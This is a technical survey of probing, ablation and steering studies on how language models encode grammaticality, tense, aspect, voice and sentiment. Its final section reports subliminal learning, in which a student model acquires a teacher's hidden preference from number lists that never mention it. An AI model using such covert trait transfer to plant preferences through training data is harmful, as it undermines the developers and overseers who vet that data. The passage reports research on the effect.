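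Minimal pairs avoid most of this difficulty, but they only show whether a model ranks two versions of a sentence correctly. People can also judge a sentence by itself.

Wang and colleagues looked for a separate record of grammaticality in six models with 1 to 9 billion weights. They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper articles and books and, where possible, made a damaged copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. A language model checked 5,000 of the damaged sentences and judged about 94% of them ungrammatical. The researchers then trained a linear probe to separate the originals from the copies, using the hidden state of the last token, usually a full stop. The probe generally worked best on the middle layers.

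BLiMP contains much subtler errors than these, but the probe still gave the grammatical sentence a higher score in 80% to 88% of its pairs, depending on the model. The models' own probabilities, averaged over the length of the sentence, did so in 75% to 80%. The results for Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights, show how much this varied between parts of grammar:

| Type of error | Probability | Probe |
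|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 83% | 95% |
| Agreement of words like "themselves" | 99% | 98% |
| Argument structure | 65% | 85% |
| Forbidden gaps in questions and similar sentences | 65% | 78% |
| Words like "ever" without a negative | 71% | 91% |
| Omitted words (ellipsis) | 82% | 74% |

The difference between the probe and sentence probability was larger when the sentences were not paired. When the researchers compared any grammatical BLiMP sentence with any ungrammatical one, probability ranked them correctly only about 60% of the time, while the probe did so 71% to 79% of the time.

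The probe was worse than probability at distinguishing plausible sentences ("The actor won the award") from less plausible ones ("The actor won the battle"), which suggests that it detects bad grammar rather than odd meanings. Its scores also correlated only weakly with probability on BLiMP (0.23 to 0.31).

The probe had one advantage in this comparison, because it learned from labelled examples of damaged text, while the probabilities came straight from the model. The comparison shows that the hidden states contain a signal of grammaticality that probability mixes with other things, but not that models judge grammar better than their outputs suggest. The signal is fairly concentrated, since probes that used only about ten of the numbers in the hidden states still worked well.

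### The word where the error arises

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used a simpler probe on 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion weights. They averaged the final-layer hidden states of grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and took the difference:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{grammatical}} - \mu_{\text{ungrammatical}}$$

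The probe classified a new sentence as grammatical if $\theta \cdot x > 0$, where $x$ is the sentence's centred hidden state. It has no weights to adjust, so it has little capacity to memorise.

They first computed $\theta$ from example sentences in linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP's 67 types of error. A probe counted as successful on one type if it did significantly better than probes with shuffled labels, by at least 5 percentage points. The success rate ranged from 13.4% of the types for the smallest model, Pythia-14m, to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. This criterion for success is lenient, and in later tests on the five models with the strongest signals, successful probes averaged only about 67% accuracy in English.

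For 40 of the types, BLiMP marks the word at which a sentence becomes ungrammatical, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump." Li and Kim computed separate probes for the word before the error, the error itself and the end of the sentence. As expected, they found no signal before the error, where nothing is wrong yet. All 25 models showed a signal at the error and still had one at the end of the sentence.

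The representation of an error seems to become more general by the end of the sentence. Successful probes were more accurate at the error, but more probes succeeded at the end. A probe computed from one type of error often worked on others too, although it did better on errors of the same kind. This advantage averaged 14.0 points at the error and 6.6 at the end of the sentence.

Li and Kim then tried to explain the signal away:

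- **Probability.** They computed $\theta$ from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If the probes had been detecting probability, this should have ruined them, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.
- **Plausibility.** Probes computed from plausible sentences lost only about 1 point on average when the test sentences were absurd.
- **Acceptability in general.** They subtracted from $\theta$ the part that it shared with directions for truth, plausibility and similar properties. This made little difference, whereas subtracting directions for other kinds of grammatical error removed the signal.

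The two studies disagree about whether a probe ranks minimal pairs better than probability does. In Li and Kim's experiments, the probe was up to 13.4 points worse in small models and up to 6.9 points better in some large ones. Li and Kim used only the final layer and a deliberately simple probe, while Wang and colleagues chose the best layer for each model and tested only models with at least a billion weights. Both studies found that larger models tend to represent grammaticality in a form that can be extracted, so they disagree mostly about how best to extract it.

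Neither study shows why predicting the next token should produce such a record. Li and Kim mention a theory about truth, that false statements tend to occur near other false statements, so detecting them helps a model predict text. The same could apply to grammatical errors if careless passages contain several. The training text may also include language lessons and linguistics papers that discuss errors. Li and Kim suggest checking the training text of models whose developers have published it.

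### Grammar shared across languages

Brinkmann and colleagues found features for tense, number and gender in the middle layer of Llama 3 and Aya 23. Some of these features are shared by more languages than others. One feature was among the 32 most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark gender. The overlap between languages was greater for properties that more languages have, such as number.

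The multilingual features were also fairly specific to each property. On average, two different grammatical values, such as past tense and plural number, had only 13.9% of their multilingual features in common. The figure for masculine and singular was 40.6%, which makes sense because a single pronoun or ending often expresses both.

These figures may overstate the sharing somewhat, because Brinkmann and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on mostly English text. An autoencoder trained this way is unlikely to learn a feature that occurs only in, say, Turkish. The researchers did check that the autoencoders could reproduce hidden states from other languages. The method also finds only features that correspond to a single direction.

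Grammaticality probes provide separate evidence on sharing across languages. Wang and colleagues' English probe for the larger Gemma model ranked 75% of Chinese minimal pairs correctly, compared with 62% for the model's own probabilities. On Dutch pairs, the probabilities did slightly better, at 86% against 84%. Li and Kim tested English probes on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin. In the Llama models, these succeeded almost as often as probes computed from the language being tested, but they succeeded much less often in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, so the extent of sharing depends on the model.

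### Script against structure

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict this. They studied units (single neurons or sparse-autoencoder features) that are active mainly in one language, in Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion weights. To find them, they measured how evenly a unit's activity is spread over languages:

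$$H = -\sum_{\ell} p_\ell \log_2 p_\ell$$

Here $p_\ell$ is the share of the unit's activity that belongs to language $\ell$. A unit that responds only to Hindi has an entropy $H$ of 0, while one that responds equally to ten languages has an entropy of 3.3 bits. Verma and colleagues kept the units with low entropy.

They then wrote the same sentences in the Latin alphabet, which changes the script but not the words or grammar. The units for romanised Hindi were largely different from those for Hindi in its own script, whereas units that recorded the language itself should have stayed the same. Across languages, the overlap (the number of shared units divided by the total number of distinct units in both sets) was usually below 0.3. At 0.3, two sets of 100 units would share about 46. Romanised text also shared almost no units with English, so the model did not simply treat it as English.

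Shuffling the words of each sentence had less effect. In languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese, the overlap between the units for normal and shuffled text was often above 0.7. The larger models could translate romanised text reasonably well, so a failure to understand it does not fully explain why they used separate units for it.

Verma and colleagues' selection of units explains most of the apparent conflict. Their method excludes features with high entropy, such as one that responds to the past tense in every language, and Brinkmann and colleagues looked for exactly such features. Verma and colleagues' study describes how models represent the identity of a language, while Brinkmann and colleagues' study describes how they represent grammar within it. Verma and colleagues call their findings complementary, but the claim in their title is broader than this evidence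 supports.

Linear probes on the units studied could predict properties of a language including its family, syntax and sounds, and did so best from units that stayed the same in both scripts. In the smaller Llama model, probes could predict language family from early layers, but sound systems only from the deepest ones.

### When grammar appears during training

Li and Subramani probed published checkpoints (copies of a model saved at successive points in training) of OLMo 2 and Pythia, in versions with about 7 billion weights. Inflection was easy to read even from the earliest checkpoints. That alone is weak evidence that the models had learned it, since Zhang and Bowman could read a good deal from untrained networks. But selectivity for inflection also rose quickly over the first few checkpoints and then hardly changed, while the representation of dictionary forms kept changing throughout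 training.

Agreement between subject and verb takes a little longer. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) tracked it in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. After 128 million tokens of training, the model chose the correct verb form about half the time, which is chance level. After 4 billion, it was right more than 90% of the time. It learned agreement with irregular plurals such as "women" before agreement across an intervening clause. Four billion tokens is only 1.4% of the 286 billion the model had been trained on by the last checkpoint studied, but it is still far more language than a person encounters by adolescence.

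To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers trained a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that reproduces the hidden states of several checkpoints from one common set of features. They then estimated how much removing feature $i$ from checkpoint $c$ would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb. This is the feature's effect, $E_i^c$, and they compared its size across checkpoints:

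$$\text{share}_i^c = \frac{|E_i^c|}{\sum_{c'} |E_i^{c'}|}$$

| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied more on particular word pieces that happen to indicate a plural, and later more on grammatical categories. A preposition could help with agreement because the noun after it, like "cabinets" in "the key to the cabinets", is not the subject. The features kept changing long after accuracy levelled off, so behavioural tests alone would have missed much of this development.

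The table shows when each feature mattered most but doesn't compare how much the features mattered. The researchers also labelled the features by hand, estimated their effects from gradients and examined only the middle layer.

They repeated the analysis on BLOOM, a multilingual model that also has about 1 billion weights. After training on 6 billion tokens, it had some detectors that worked only in English, including one for main verbs. By 341 billion tokens, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their most influential agreement features than at 55 billion, although accuracy had barely changed. So languages can come to share more features even after a model has learned the grammar of each one.

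Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of those that Hindi did share responded to punctuation and brackets. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that this is because the four European languages use the same alphabet and have similar subject-verb agreement, whereas a Hindi verb may agree with its object, depending on aspect. Their comparison can't separate the two explanations, because Hindi and Arabic differ from the European languages in both respects. Romanised Hindi could help, since it has Hindi grammar but uses the English alphabet. If it shared many more agreement features with Spanish than ordinary Hindi does, script would be the main obstacle.

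## Does a model use the properties that a probe finds?

Belinkov warns that a model may not use what a probe finds. To test this, researchers have to change the hidden state and see what happens to the output. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) calls this causal probing, in contrast to classical probing, which only looks for a correlation. Only 19% of the studies in the review by Graichen and colleagues intervened in this way.

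### A task that does not need tense

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which tense was useless. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding from one sentence whether a second is true, false or impossible to judge. They kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network tell the answers apart. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on a random sample of the same size with all tenses.

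They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense using the networks' sentence vectors. They tested it on verbs that were not in its training data, so memorising verbs would not help. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

| Network | Trained on all tenses | Trained on past tense only |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the word vectors | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Recurrent, average of the states | 82.9% | 82.8% |
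| Recurrent, largest value in each dimension | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Recurrent, last state | 80.4% | 78.4% |

The probe could read tense almost as easily from networks that did not need it as from networks that did. Much of this information came from the word embeddings. The networks started with a ready-made set called GloVe, and when random vectors replaced it, the probe's accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%. Even then, accuracy differed little between networks whose training sentences varied in tense and networks whose training sentences did not.

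A simpler experiment shows that a network can retain information irrelevant to its task. The researchers trained a network to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, "a" or "b", and inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. The "c" did not affect the answer, yet a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information, perhaps because they had less room for it.

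The rules that selected past-tense sentences agreed with the labels of a standard probing dataset only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences may have remained. Still, the results show that a probe can succeed on a property that the task does not require. They don't show that language models ignore tense, because predicting text often requires it. The gap between what a probe finds and what a model uses also occurs in translation. Ravichander and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Vanmassenhove and others, who could extract tense from a translation encoder but found that the decoder may lose part of it.

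### Removing a property

If a model uses a property, removing it from the hidden states should make the model's predictions worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT with a method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, the new state is $h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$.
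3. Train another classifier on the new states, and repeat until none does noticeably better than the majority baseline.

Removing anything from a hidden state can lower a model's accuracy, so as a control the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. In a second control, they gave the model the true labels for the removed property and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovered, the loss of the property could explain the drop.

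The table shows how often BERT correctly filled in a hidden word when they changed its final layer.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 78.3% | 57.0% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 84.4% | 57.0% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 90.7% | 57.7% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
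| Whether a phrase starts here | 85.5% | 57.7% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| Whether a phrase ends here | 83.2% | 57.7% | 56.2% | 57.3% |

BERT evidently needs parts of speech to predict words, especially small grammatical words. Without the 12 tags, its accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while its accuracy on verbs fell only from 47% to 35%. In some sentences, its prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "of" to "say". The 45 tags include tense, but Elazar and colleagues did not remove tense by itself.

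A probe could find phrase boundaries about as accurately as parts of speech, but removing them from BERT's final layer had little effect. Removing them from the middle layers did more harm, although the loss was still small. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and still carry them in the final layer without using them there.

The layer where a probe works best is therefore not always the one where the property matters most. Removing the 12 part-of-speech tags was particularly damaging around layer 3, but probes could read these tags accurately only from the last layers. This mismatch is a reason to be cautious about the many studies that locate syntax in a model's middle layers because probes do best there.

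The method can remove too little because it deletes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers can sometimes rebuild the property from what is left. When BERT's input included the word in question, removing the 12 tags from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only about 6 to 13 points.

The procedure can also remove too much. To hide the grammatical relations between words, it needed 20 rounds with 41 directions each, or 820 directions in total, although BERT's hidden states have only 768 dimensions. Word prediction accuracy fell to 4.7%, the same as with random directions, so this result doesn't show whether BERT uses grammatical relations. Elazar and colleagues warn against reading too much causation into their results. They found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removing the property, but with only six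 properties, they could have detected only a very strong correlation.

### Removing the trace of the passive

In *Tracking the Traces of Passivization and Negation in Contextualized Representations* (2020), Celikkanat, Virpioja and colleagues applied the same method to voice. They used pairs such as "The mafia kidnapped the millionaire" and "The millionaire was kidnapped by the mafia". A program generated 1,000 pairs from templates, and another 276 came from an existing dataset. The researchers compared BERT with two transformer encoders, one trained to translate English into German and the other into German and Greek.

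A linear classifier using only the verb's hidden state classified template sentences as active or passive with at least 99% accuracy in BERT and between 86% and 91% in the translation encoders. The hidden states of nouns also encoded voice. After two rounds of removing information about voice, accuracy fell to about 50%, chance level.

The researchers then measured how far apart the two states of the same word were, such as "kidnapped" in the active sentence and "kidnapped" in the passive one:

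$$D = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i^{\text{active}} - x_i^{\text{passive}} \rVert$$

Here $S$ is the set of sentence pairs. This distance fell sharply after the removal, especially in the translation encoders, while the distances between words in sentences of the same voice did not. The removal therefore seems to have erased the difference in voice and kept most other information.

They also tested whether the directions they had found in the template sentences worked on the other dataset. Removing these directions made voice much harder to detect in the translation encoders, but a new classifier could usually still detect it in BERT. This suggests that translation had produced a more general record of voice, and that more of BERT's record depended on the kind of sentence. But even the translation encoders had no single direction for voice. When the researchers used one type of word,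 such as verbs, to find the directions and then removed them from another type, such as subjects, a classifier typically remained more than 80% accurate.

The classifiers may have detected word position, which is simpler than voice. The kidnapper comes first in the active sentence and last in the passive one, so a classifier could succeed on that noun from its position alone. Comparing the results with those from an untrained network would have helped rule this out. Celikkanat and colleagues also measured the similarity of words in the encoder without passing the altered states on to the rest of the model, so they did not test whether its output depends on voice.

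### A neuron for tense

Changing a property is more informative than removing it, because we can predict a specific effect. If a number in the hidden state represents tense, changing it from its usual value for the past to that for the present should turn "supported" into "supports". Simply damaging the network is unlikely to do that.

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) tried this on individual neurons, the numbers that make up a hidden state, in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained 18 recurrent networks with attention on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, three for each language, and the other three were English autoencoders. The three networks for each language learned from different sets of 500,000 sentences.

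The researchers first looked for important neurons without using any grammatical labels. They reasoned that if separately trained networks develop similar neurons, these neurons probably matter. Their main measure for neuron $i$ of network $m$ was its highest correlation $\rho$ with any neuron $j$ of another network $m'$:

$$\text{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} \big|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\big|$$

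Researchers tested how much an English–Spanish translation network relies on particular neurons by setting them to zero. Zeroing the 50 highest-ranked of its 500 neurons lowered its score by 15 to 20 BLEU points, while zeroing the 50 lowest-ranked lowered it by only 2 or 3. Many of the top neurons encoded a word's position in the sentence, and position explained 92% of the variation in one neuron's activation.

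One neuron in an English–Arabic network tended to have a positive activation for present-tense verbs such as "recognizes" and a negative one for past-tense verbs such as "published". Its activation was also negative for "held", which has no "-ed" ending. But it was weakly positive for plural nouns such as "videos", probably because they end in "-s" like many present-tense verbs. On its own, the neuron predicted tense with an F1 score of only 0.56.

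The researchers then looked for the neuron most similar to this one in each of the other networks. Some of the correlations were negative, but the table omits the sign because a network can represent the past with either high or low values.

| Target language | Strongest correlation with the tense neuron in each network |
|---|---|
| Arabic (the other two networks) | 0.66, 0.57 |
| French | 0.69, 0.58, 0.48 |
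| Spanish | 0.56, 0.36, 0.22 |
| Russian | 0.50, 0.39, 0.29 |
| Chinese | 0.51, 0.30, 0.18 |
| English (autoencoder) | 0.33, 0.19, 0.03 |

The autoencoders had the weakest counterparts, which fits with Shi and colleagues' probes failing to find tense in their own autoencoders. Bisazza and Tump's idea of a "lazy" encoder would predict low correlations for Chinese, which lacks tense marking, and Bau and colleagues point out that these were somewhat low. But they were barely lower than the correlations for Spanish, which marks tense on almost every main verb, and with three networks for each language, the difference could easily be chance.

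### Changing the tense of a translation

To change a translation, the researchers ran the encoder as usual and then overwrote the chosen neuron at the word they wanted to change. They set it to

$$\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

where $\mu_1$ is the neuron's average for the original tense, $\mu_2$ is its average for the desired one and $\beta$ sets the strength. With $\beta = -1$, the neuron takes its average value for the desired tense, and with $\beta = -2$ it goes twice as far. The decoder then wrote the translation. A separate program matched the English verb to its Spanish counterpart, and a grammatical tagger identified the tense.

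| Change of one neuron | Desired tense | Original tense | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 67% | 7% | 1% | 25% |
| Present to past | 49% | 8% | 1% | 42% |

Changing a single neuron rarely left the original tense in place. The success rate for turning present into past was lower mostly because, in some translations, the English verb no longer matched any word with a tense. Bau and colleagues count these as partial successes, but some may be poor translations. At the best setting for tense, the intervention lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points.

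In one example, the verb in the Spanish translation of "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" changed from "apoyó" to "apoyaba" to "apoya" as the researchers varied the neuron's value. The first two are past forms, but "apoyaba" presents the support as ongoing, so the neuron affected aspect as well as tense. In Chinese, the researchers had to use a much larger value, and the translation then gained a word that marks an action in progress.

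Other properties were harder to control. With five neurons, the best success rates were 37% for number and 21% for gender, and adding more neurons didn't help. Bau and colleagues suspect that the networks spread these properties over more neurons. Gender may also be harder to control because most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so the decoder can change it only by choosing another noun. In one example, the feminine "partes" ("parties" to an agreement) became the masculine "partidos", which usually means political parties.

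### Steering tense and aspect in language models

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, ran a similar experiment on Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). They studied the twelve English combinations of three tenses (past, present and future) and four aspects (simple, progressive, perfect and perfect progressive), from "she drives" to "she will have been driving". They used 1,543 labelled sentences, some from newspapers and others written by GPT-4o to fill in the rare forms, and tested their probes on another 281.

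The linear probes took as input the sum of a sentence's hidden states, adjusted for length. For both Llama and Qwen, the best probes reached an F1 score of 1.0 for tense and 0.98 for aspect. For the exact combination of the two, they reached 0.93 for Llama and 0.92 for Qwen. Scores were already above 0.9 at the word embeddings, before the models had processed any context. This is unsurprising, since words like "will" and "had" and endings like "-ing" are enough to identify most of the forms.

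For each value $w$, such as past or progressive, the researchers computed a direction from the hidden states $h_w$ of sentences with that value:

$$\ell_w = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h_w)^{\dagger}\, \mathbb{E}(h_w)}{\lVert \mathrm{Cov}(h_w)^{\dagger}\, \mathbb{E}(h_w) \rVert}$$

The numerator starts with the average hidden state, $\mathbb{E}(h_w)$. Multiplying it by the pseudo-inverse of the covariance gives less weight to directions in which these sentences vary a lot among themselves. The difference between future and past had a cosine similarity of 0.02 with the difference between progressive and perfect, so the two directions were almost at right angles. Across all such pairs, at the layers where steering worked best, the cosine similarity averaged 0.045 in Llama and 0.118 in Qwen.

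These values show that the tense and aspect directions have little in common, which suggests that the models represent the two properties separately. They don't show that the models have arranged the directions in a special way, because directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to right angles unless something makes them similar. For two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the cosine is typically within about 0.02 of zero.

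To steer a model, the researchers added the direction for the desired value to the hidden state at the last position of one layer, each time the model produced a token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, \ell_{\text{target}}$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength. Llama needed values of 5 to 25 and Qwen values of 100 to 250, largely because Qwen's hidden states contain larger numbers. The researchers also tried removing the original value, $\ell_{\text{source}}$, at the same time:

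$$h' = h + \alpha\, \ell_{\text{target}} - (h \cdot \ell_{\text{source}})\, \ell_{\text{source}}$$

This usually brought no clear benefit, and subtracting the whole source direction at full strength often made the results worse.

When the prompt only asked for a sentence, steering produced the intended tense in 94% of cases in Llama and 96% in Qwen. For aspect, the rates were 66% and 51%. Steering was much less successful when the prompt contained examples. In one task, the model had to copy a sentence after seeing two others copied, and in the other, it had to change a sentence's tense or aspect in the same way as the examples. The best result on these tasks was 73%, for tense in Qwen, and the worst was 18%, for aspect in both models. In the copying task, the prompt required the original tense, so steering had to override that instruction as well as the model's usual tendency.

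Steering probably works less well on open-ended sentences than the high rates suggest. The rates come from the best setting in a search over all layers and many strengths, and some sentences would have had the intended tense without steering. In one of the study's examples, the model wrote about a sunset in the past tense both with and without steering towards the past.

Klerings and colleagues also scored the steered sentences with their own probes, after feeding each finished sentence back to the model without steering. This is less circular than probing the steered hidden states, because the model had to express the tense in words. But a probe can misclassify unusual sentences, which steering tends to produce. A separate tagger, like the one Bau and colleagues used, would have been a stronger test.

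### What else steering changes

Steering often changed the topic as well as the tense. Without steering, three similar prompts produced sentences about a sunset, the sunshine and a company policy. When the researchers steered Llama towards the present, all three prompts produced sentences in which someone introduces themselves as a 25-year-old. In the copying task, steering towards the past turned "He has thought about this" into "He had not thought about anything else", which has the intended tense but a different meaning. Other outputs had no verb or were repetitive, and the researchers counted these as failures.

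Steering either tense or aspect also tended to disturb the other. On average, fewer than half of the outputs gained the intended value, kept the other property unchanged and remained coherent. This is evidence against the claim that the model handles tense and aspect independently. The two directions may be almost at right angles in one layer, but later layers can still combine them to produce a verb form. For example, the future perfect needs "will have", and each word depends on both properties.

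The position of the intervention mattered too. In one copying example, Llama changed "It is snowing" to "It was snowing" when the researchers steered it just before it produced the verb, or at every part of the verb in the prompt. Steering only the last part of the verb in the prompt had no effect, and steering at every step of the output produced "It was a day". The researchers tested only a few sentences this way, but the example shows that a failed intervention is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a property, because the intervention may have come at the wrong word.

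Successful steering shows that the model's later layers respond to a direction, but the model could respond to a large artificial push and ordinarily rely on something else. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) lists faithfulness and selectivity among the unresolved problems of such interventions. Removing the same direction would help show whether the model ordinarily relies on it. If adding the past-tense direction produces past verbs, and removing it makes the model worse at choosing between "walked" and "walks" but not between "walked" and "ran", the model very probably uses that direction for tense.

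### Do better probe results mean better grammar?

The strongest evidence against relying on probes comes from a comparison of models. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, asked whether models with more readable syntax also make better grammatical choices. They tested 32 models, with up to 8 billion weights, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, RoBERTa and T5. For each one, they trained three kinds of linear probe to recover the links between words in a parse tree. They then compared the share of correct links, $x$, with the model's accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs, $y$:

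$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \epsilon$$

If readable syntax went with good grammar, the slope $\beta_1$ would be clearly positive.

| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural (distances between words in the tree) | 0.133 | 0.117 | 4.9% |
| Structural, with a restricted transformation | 0.127 | 0.157 | 3.5% |
| Head word (which word each word depends on) | 0.000 | 0.998 | none |

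None of the three relationships was statistically significant. The researchers then looked at BLiMP's 13 areas of grammar separately and found a significant relationship for only two of the probes, and only in the agreement of words like "themselves". They suspect that this was a coincidence, because a control probe produced a similar result. Its accuracy at predicting the distances between words' GloVe vectors, which have little to do with sentence structure, was related to how well the models handled irregular word forms.

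They also checked individual sentences from four difficult tests. For subject–verb agreement, the link between the subject and the verb should matter most. But in three of the four tests, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only about 40% to 60% of cases for most models. Unrelated results could easily match that often. If a probe is right 70% of the time and a model is independently right 60% of the time, their results match in $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 54\%$ of cases.

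Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing does not predict grammatical performance at all, and that behavioural tests remain the best measure of what models know. The first claim is slightly too strong. With 32 models, the slope for the structural probe has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.30. This rules out a close relationship, but a model with a probe score 10 points higher could still score up to 3 points higher on BLiMP. The study also covers only English, and many BLiMP sentences test knowledge of particular words as well as sentence structure.

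The result is compatible with the successful interventions because the studies tested different things. Agarwal and colleagues compared different models, while Bau and colleagues and Klerings and colleagues changed the hidden states of one model at a time. Two models could both use tense to choose their verbs, even if one stores it in a form that a linear probe reads less well. The studies also examined different properties. Tense often depends on one or two words, whereas a parse tree links every word in the sentence, and a model may need only a few of those links to choose the right verb.

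Interventions on syntax have given less consistent results than interventions on tense. In a 2021 study cited by Agarwal and colleagues, Tucker and others altered the syntactic information that a probe had found. This sometimes changed the model's behaviour as predicted, but not for all models or all probes.

A probe's score is therefore a poor guide to how much a model uses a property, and researchers have to test each property by intervening. The evidence is strongest for tense, where changing one neuron or adding one direction usually produced the predicted verb form. It is weaker for aspect, number and gender. For voice, the decisive experiment has not been done, but researchers have the tools for it. They could remove information about the passive from an English–German encoder, as Celikkanat and colleagues did, let the decoder translate the altered states, and count how many English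 passives still become German ones.

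## Do models also pick up unlabelled properties that are not grammatical?

Language models also learn unlabelled properties unrelated to grammar, such as sentiment, which any reader of a product review can recognise. Some of these properties are invisible to readers. For example, a model can acquire a preference for cats from lists of numbers that another model wrote.

### A unit that tracks sentiment

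Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. They trained it only to predict the next byte (roughly one character) of each review. Its hidden state had 4,096 units. A single pass through the text took about a month.

The researchers then trained a linear probe on the frozen hidden states to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The probe was 91.8% accurate, compared with 90.2% for the best earlier system, a combination of 30 models. It beat all previous results even when trained on a few hundred labelled sentences.

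The probe worked well with few labels when a penalty pushed the weights of unhelpful units towards zero. This suggested that only a few units mattered, and when the researchers inspected the weights, they found a single unit that tracked sentiment. On longer film reviews from the website IMDB, a simple threshold on this unit was 92.30% accurate. A probe on all 4,096 units reached 92.88%, only 0.58 points higher.

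Radford and colleagues also held the unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews. At 1 it produced lines like "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative reviews still included praise, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. The researchers gave examples but no success rate, so this is weaker evidence than the counts from later experiments on tense.

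The prediction argument can explain why the network tracked sentiment. A review that starts with a complaint is more likely to mention a refund later, so storing information about the complaint lowers the loss on many later bytes. The argument doesn't explain why the network used a single unit. Radford and colleagues suggest that the network's design may have helped, because its gates act on each unit separately.

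How well the model captured the property also depended on its training text. On Yelp reviews of businesses, the probe reached 95.22% when trained on all the labelled data, slightly less than a linear classifier that counted words and short phrases (95.64%). Yelp reviewers discuss hospitality and location, which matter little in product reviews.

Later work found sentiment in transformers too, usually as a direction rather than a single unit. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) that one direction captured most of the sentiment across a range of models and tasks. Removing this direction eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. Removing it only at commas eliminated 36%, nearly half as much. Commas have no sentiment, so the model must have used them to store a summary of the preceding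 words.

A single direction may still be too simple a description of how a model represents sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the direction researchers find can vary with their data and with how they train the probe. It compares positive and negative descriptions of the same event to test whether the model's representation of sentiment also changes with how a writer uses it.

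### A preference in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and others described an effect they called *subliminal learning*. A *teacher* model with some trait writes text that does not mention the trait, and a *student* model that trains on this text acquires the trait anyway. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, used the following version of the experiment:

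1. They instructed the teacher, a copy of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, to love cats.
2. They asked it to continue short lists of numbers. A similar teacher that loved owls continued one list with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436.
3. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
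5. They asked this student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

With 25,800 lists, the student named cats 87% of the time when trained with rank-1 *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) and 3% of the time with full fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds a restricted change to each weight matrix. The rank sets how many directions this change can use. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights without this restriction.

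The effect extends beyond language. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), students that trained on numbers from an unrelated visual task chose the teacher's favourite animal 40.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% for students of an unbiased teacher.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and others also proved a theorem about teachers and students that start with the same weights, $\theta_0$. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step towards the trait, which changes its weights by $\Delta_T$. Its outputs on an unrelated input then change by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the student learns to match these outputs by reducing the squared error, its first step is

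$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

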